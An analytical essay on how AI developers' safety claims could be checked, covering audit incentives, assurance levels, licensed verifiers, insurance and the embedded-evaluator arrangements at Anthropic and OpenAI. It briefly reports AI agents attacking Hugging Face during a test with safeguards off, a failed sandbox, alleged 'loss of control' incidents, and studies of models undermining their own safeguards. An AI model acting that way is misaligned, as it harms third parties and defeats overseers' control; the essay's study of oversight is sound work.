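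AI developers' public calls for regulation would be less strange if they asked for different things in private. Reuters' *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants Congress to require testing standards, independent assessments and incident reports. A firm that expects Congress to do nothing can ask for strict rules without expecting to have to follow them. A national law could also replace stricter state laws, as the White House had proposed in March. Drafts of the bills that OpenAI's lobbyists support or oppose would show which kind of law it wants.

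Private doubts are the hardest feature to observe. Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September and said the two companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. He gave up a job to say so, so he was probably sincere. But honest colleagues disagree about risk, and one researcher's view doesn't show what the executives believed when they spoke. The internal records Hawley requested from OpenAI could show more if they include what the people who approved the tests thought of the sandbox before it failed.

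## Audits and who chooses, pays for and admits the auditor

Dave Orr's assurance that Anthropic had searched its transcripts would be stronger evidence if someone outside Anthropic had repeated the search. A firm's reassurance deserves more weight when the firm is less likely to give it about an unsafe system. Safeguards can make this less likely by ensuring that a low estimate of risk doesn't save the firm money, by limiting its discretion through methods and thresholds fixed before anyone has seen the results, or by making its claims checkable, so that wrong ones will probably be discovered. Audits mainly make claims checkable, although a firm that expects a check also has less to gain from a flattering answer.

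How much an audit adds depends on the auditor. In the earlier example, a system approved by the leaning assessor still had a 15% chance of being dangerous. Suppose an auditor must also approve each system, and never rejects a safe one. If the auditor catches half of the unsafe systems that the firm passed, the chance of danger after both approvals falls to 8%. If it catches a tenth, the chance is 14%, barely lower than with the firm's approval alone.

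A firm that can choose its auditor can get a lenient one even if every auditor is honest. Suppose five auditors each estimate a risk whose true value is 10, and their estimates vary around that value with a standard deviation of 2. If the firm hears all five estimates in private and hires the auditor with the lowest, it will publish a figure of about 7.7 on average, compared with 10 if the auditor were picked at random.

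### What an auditor can see and conclude

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much checking lies behind an auditor's conclusion:

| Level | Time | What the auditor sees | What it can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; a few internal papers; the firm's written statements | How one system performs on the auditor's own tests |
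| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals; samples of training and test logs; records of decisions and past incidents; staff from several departments | Whether the firm ran its tests as it described, and whether its practice matches its policy |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models' internals, with continuous monitoring and authority to look into any concern | Whether the firm has made subtler errors, with some protection against deliberate deception |
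| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The firm's systems, computing hardware and governance in full | That the firm has not deceived the auditor about anything important |

They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The two highest levels are not yet feasible.

For self-assessments, the step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most. An AAL-1 auditor can test a model but must largely trust the firm's account of how it trained the model. An AAL-2 auditor reruns a sample of the firm's own tests and asks staff how they really made decisions, and would have a good chance of noticing a survey in which only the worried employees got a follow-up call. Brundage and colleagues caution that audits at both levels are better at finding mistakes than fraud.

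An audit can also be right about the system it examined but wrong about the company, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. A developer may protect its public model well while its staff use a riskier version with wider permissions. It may also change a filter or add a tool the week after the audit ends. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test with the usual safeguards off, so an audit of ChatGPT alone could have given the company a perfect score that month. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine whole companies, including their internal use of models, and findings to expire once the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

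The paper's many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all assess AI developers and would have more work if governments followed the paper's advice. The levels are still useful because they specify what an auditor can't conclude.

### Private verifiers licensed by the state

Several American proposals would have private bodies, called independent verification organisations, check AI developers. The government would decide what outcomes it wants and license the verifiers, which would compete to certify developers. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, also published by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), traces the idea to the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who calls it "regulatory markets". Dean Ball has argued for a version that he compares to bank supervision, and the nonprofit Fathom has turned that version into model legislation.

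Connecticut has gone furthest in setting up such a system. Its AI law, enacted in spring 2026, creates a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five verifiers. A developer with a certificate would have an advantage in court but not full protection from liability. Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, which would report to federal overseers.

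An AI Frontiers essay describes California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, as having failed, but later press coverage reported that Governor Newsom signed it on September 9. In the version the essay describes, developers could gain protection from lawsuits by meeting the standards of a private body accredited by the state attorney general. A second bill, AB 1405, began in 2025 as a plan for AI auditors to enrol with a state agency.

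In all these schemes the state decides who may act as a verifier, but the developer would typically choose and pay the verifier. Illinois' SB 315 makes annual audits compulsory, unlike the auditor laws that California passed in September. But requiring an audit doesn't make the auditor independent. The plants in Gujarat also had to have audits, and most of the trouble came from their choosing and paying the auditors.

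### The case for competing verifiers, and the case against

Supporters of the model argue that legislators understand frontier AI less well than the companies that build it, and that rules written in advance can't keep up. They say private verifiers would be closer to the technology, and competition would push them to improve their methods. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, adds that the arrangement would "insulate the facts" from political choices.

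The division of labour is the most attractive part of this arrangement. If the state sets the outcome that developers must achieve, developers no longer decide how much risk other people should bear. The verifier handles measurement and inference, where technical skill matters. But the state has to define the outcome precisely. If a law requires only "reasonable" safety, a verifier chosen by the developer will decide what is safe enough.

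Keller Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, argues that competition between verifiers would lower standards. A verifier that demands more than the legal minimum takes more of its clients' time and money, and they can switch to another. His main example is the credit rating agencies before the financial crisis, which also had the government's approval. They kept their market share by being lenient, and the penalties came years later and were too small to threaten them. Discipline is not much stricter in accounting. The accountants of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, were fined $745,000, and since Arthur Andersen, governments have been reluctant to destroy another big accounting firm because so few are left.

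Scholl also compares Fathom's plan with an earlier one by Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic, under which the private regulator could impose real penalties. As Scholl reads Fathom's plan, a verifier's only serious sanction is to refuse certification, which also ends its income from that client. He thinks customers would not correct this, because some would see light oversight as a sign that the developer was concentrating on features.

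The comparison with credit-rating agencies is strong on incentives, and Griffin and Tang's work on inflated ratings supports it, but it doesn't prove that verifiers would fail. A state could withdraw a lenient verifier's licence much faster than regulators acted against the rating agencies, if it had some way to detect the leniency before a disaster happened.

AI Frontiers instead proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance, so that whoever assesses the risk loses money by underestimating it. Suppose the law requires $1 billion of cover and the true chance of a full claim is 1 in 100 a year, which gives the insurer an expected cost of $10 million a year. If the insurer accepts the developer's estimate of 1 in 1,000 and charges $1.5 million a year, it will lose an average of $8.5 million a year, so it has a good reason to hire its own testers.

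Insurance changes the incentives of both the assessor and the firm, but it handles rare disasters badly. An insurer that underpriced a disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year would still have about a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim, and meanwhile it would win customers from more careful rivals. If its cover were limited to $1 billion, it would also lose no more from a $100 billion catastrophe than from a $1 billion one.

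### Could a regulator copy the Gujarat reforms?

In Gujarat, auditors reported far more truthfully when researchers assigned them at random, paid them from a central fund, rechecked some of their readings and rewarded accuracy. This is the best experimental evidence that the auditing arrangement was at fault rather than the auditors, so it is a good case to compare AI audits against.

Central payment would be the easiest part of the Gujarat reform to copy. If five AI developers each paid $10 million a year into a state fund, the cost would be trivial compared with their revenue, and no auditor would depend on a client for its fee. Central payment might achieve less than it did in Gujarat, since the agents in Moore and colleagues' experiments favoured their clients even when paid a flat fee.

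Random assignment needs several capable auditors, but few organisations can evaluate a frontier model. Connecticut's limit of five verifiers would be just enough for a lottery. Scholl points out that assigning verifiers by lot removes the competition for clients that was supposed to drive them to improve. A state could instead make verifiers compete for assignments by giving more to those whose past findings had held up, so that they gained by being right rather than by pleasing developers.

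That depends on rechecks, which are the hardest part to transfer to AI. In Gujarat an engineer could climb the same chimney a week or two later and take another reading. For AI, a second team could rerun a random fifth of an auditor's tests, or a regulator could give the auditor a model with a planted fault and see whether the auditor found it. Either check would reveal an auditor who didn't do the work, but not whether the chance of a catastrophe is one in 1,000 or one in 100. A regulator also can't learn much from averages, because there are only a handful of AI developers, compared with 473 plants in Gujarat.

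A regulator could therefore copy the reforms largely for measurements and partly for inferences. Adequacy judgements have no true value for a second engineer to measure.

### The promise of employee-like access

AI developers began making voluntary arrangements before any of these laws could be tested. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess its models and training. He cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI. Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement whose signatories promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update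 on independent evaluators* (2026).

Until then, the usual terms had given developers a great deal of control. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed Anthropic's August report under terms that let the company veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, but readers could know that only because METR told them.

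Anthropic's new terms, announced on October 15, are considerably better. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing what was removed.

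Only METR gets these terms. Anthropic has three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August report, is in that tier. Reuters also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets.

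METR's November finding that Anthropic might already have crossed its own research-speed threshold is the best evidence that the change mattered. Anthropic had judged otherwise and could not stop METR from saying so. The public learned of the disagreement, but redactions hid much of the argument.

In October METR also published proposals for how developers in general should treat evaluators. It asked for private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. For assessments of whether unreleased models behave as intended, it wanted a broad survey of misbehaviour, including internal incidents. It said evaluators running experiments should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as "an employee studying similar questions" (quoted in Mother Jones).

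### OpenAI's four assessors

On November 16 OpenAI named four outside organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a different task:

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
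| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the safeguards on themselves or their successors | OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may interview |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | No publication of results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

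These arrangements fall well short of what Altman promised. Apollo's six staff will stay for four months and Transluce's team for six weeks, so the access isn't ongoing. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that none of the four evaluators will do the main job in the original pledge, checking whether the company follows its own safety commitments. That is the most serious gap, because an evaluator with that job would have examined decisions like OpenAI's narrow reading of its framework in February.

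ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the assessments to the White House accord. The assessments may well satisfy the accord, which is much less demanding than Altman's pledge.

The evaluators present their pilots as a beginning. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and has editorial control of its report, and it plans a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees the company on behalf of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will receive the unredacted findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly as an essential part of the deal. According to UA.News'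 *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for security, technical or commercial reasons but has agreed not to do so merely because it is unfavourable.

Critics focus on whom the assessors can talk to. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees at all, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

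The approved list of interviewees could greatly affect whether an assessor hears about a problem. Suppose five of 100 relevant employees know about a serious problem and an assessor interviews 20. If the assessor picks them at random, there is a 68% chance of interviewing at least one of the five. If the firm draws up the list, the chance could be zero, even if a manager left those five out only because they were busy.

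The publishing restriction on Transluce does more damage than the one on Apollo. Apollo can't report what an OpenAI employee told it unless Apollo establishes the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it, but it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Readers then know that something is missing and can be suspicious, as they should be according to Milgrom's theory. Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models, which are the models that cause trouble before release. Because the ban covers good and bad results alike, readers can't infer anything from Transluce's silence.

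METR's task is narrow but fairly well chosen, because the largest training run is a sensible place to look for misbehaviour and METR can set its own priorities within it. If OpenAI had wanted only a flattering result, it could have offered a smaller and older model. If METR found no misbehaviour, that would still be weak evidence about the company's other runs.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired were harsher, arguing that the new structure makes it easy for the company to hide things. They had worked closely with the METR team on the Hugging Face investigation. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled outside auditors haggling over small improvements in access in his last week, although Altman had already promised far more. Being fired may have inclined the researchers to think badly of the company, but Balesni was describing something he saw, and Transluce's published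 terms are consistent with his account.

### Can auditors be captured too?

Four days after Amodei's pledge, the pseudonymous Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to step aside under the independence rules for accountants. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw.

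Social ties between evaluators and developers are what Kwak would call a route to cultural capture, and refusing money doesn't block it. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but developers give it access and computing credits. An evaluator that depends on access has a reason not to offend whoever grants it. If it would lose next year's access by writing a harsh report, it may sincerely conclude that softer wording is fairer, as an auditor does with a valued client.

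METR's conduct so far counts against the stronger version of this charge, because an evaluator wholly captured by Anthropic would be unlikely to announce that the company might be past its own threshold. But one such report can't rule out a milder bias, and METR agreed with Anthropic's overall rating every time.

Lack of staff and time may be the more immediate weakness. According to Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated heavily to AI agents, and one researcher described the agents' output as often incomplete, wrong or overconfident. Even an independent auditor could miss a great deal under those conditions.

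Comparing these arrangements with bank supervision makes them look stronger than they are, because a bank can't ask its supervisor to leave, whereas OpenAI could choose not to renew a six-week pilot. German supervisors had legal authority and still approved models that understated risk, because they examined each model separately. Brundage and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods between jobs at developers and auditors, standard terms that stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, and a public body to audit the auditors. These measures would reduce the influence of money and career incentives more than that of friendship.

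METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) includes a less demanding protection, a statement of whether the four companies' redactions removed anything important to its conclusions. The statement is quite useful to readers who distrust only the companies, but of little use to those who distrust METR.

A different objection is that there may be too little to audit. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies don't make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI that anyone could clearly prove or disprove, and researchers have no settled way to measure that risk. If she is right, replacing a lenient auditor with a strict one would affect how harsh the verdict is more than how accurate it is. She wants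 the evidence published so that others can develop the standards.

### Whistleblowers, penalties and forecasts

Whistleblower protections work best against deliberate misreporting, such as managers lowering a risk figure, because employees who sincerely share their managers' optimism have nothing to report. California's SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain safety staff who report catastrophic dangers. OpenAI tells staff to speak up about serious safety risks and promises not to retaliate, under a policy that also covers reports to outsiders. According to thezvi, OpenAI dismissed the three researchers ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration on safety. Even if the dismissals were justified, they may weaken the promise not to retaliate and make employees hesitate to tell an embedded assessor anything awkward.

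Penalties for false statements change a company's incentives only for claims that somebody can disprove. Suppose an accurate statement would delay a release by a month, costing the company $5 million, and the state has a 10% chance of proving a false one. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, so the expected fine would be $100,000. The fine would have to exceed $50 million to make lying unprofitable. Larger fines would also encourage vaguer statements, so they work better when the law requires specific ones. Lawsuits can also help by forcing a company to hand over internal records. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and such records might show what the company's managers believed at the time.

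Registering forecasts before testing reduces a developer's discretion and would supply some of the clear claims that Cotra finds lacking. A developer could deposit a dated document with a regulator that says how many of the 40 networks it expects the model to break into, what score would stop the release, and how it reads any ambiguous rule. It could not then claim after a bad result that the rule didn't apply to coding models. The forecasts would also create a track record. If a developer makes 20 predictions with 90% confidence and 18 come true, its confidence looks about right. If only 12 do, readers should trust its other confident statements less, because a developer whose confidence was accurate would do that badly only about once in 2,400 times. A developer could improve its record by making easy predictions, so an outsider should choose the questions. Even a good record at predicting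 test scores would not show how well the developer can judge a catastrophe that no test reproduces.
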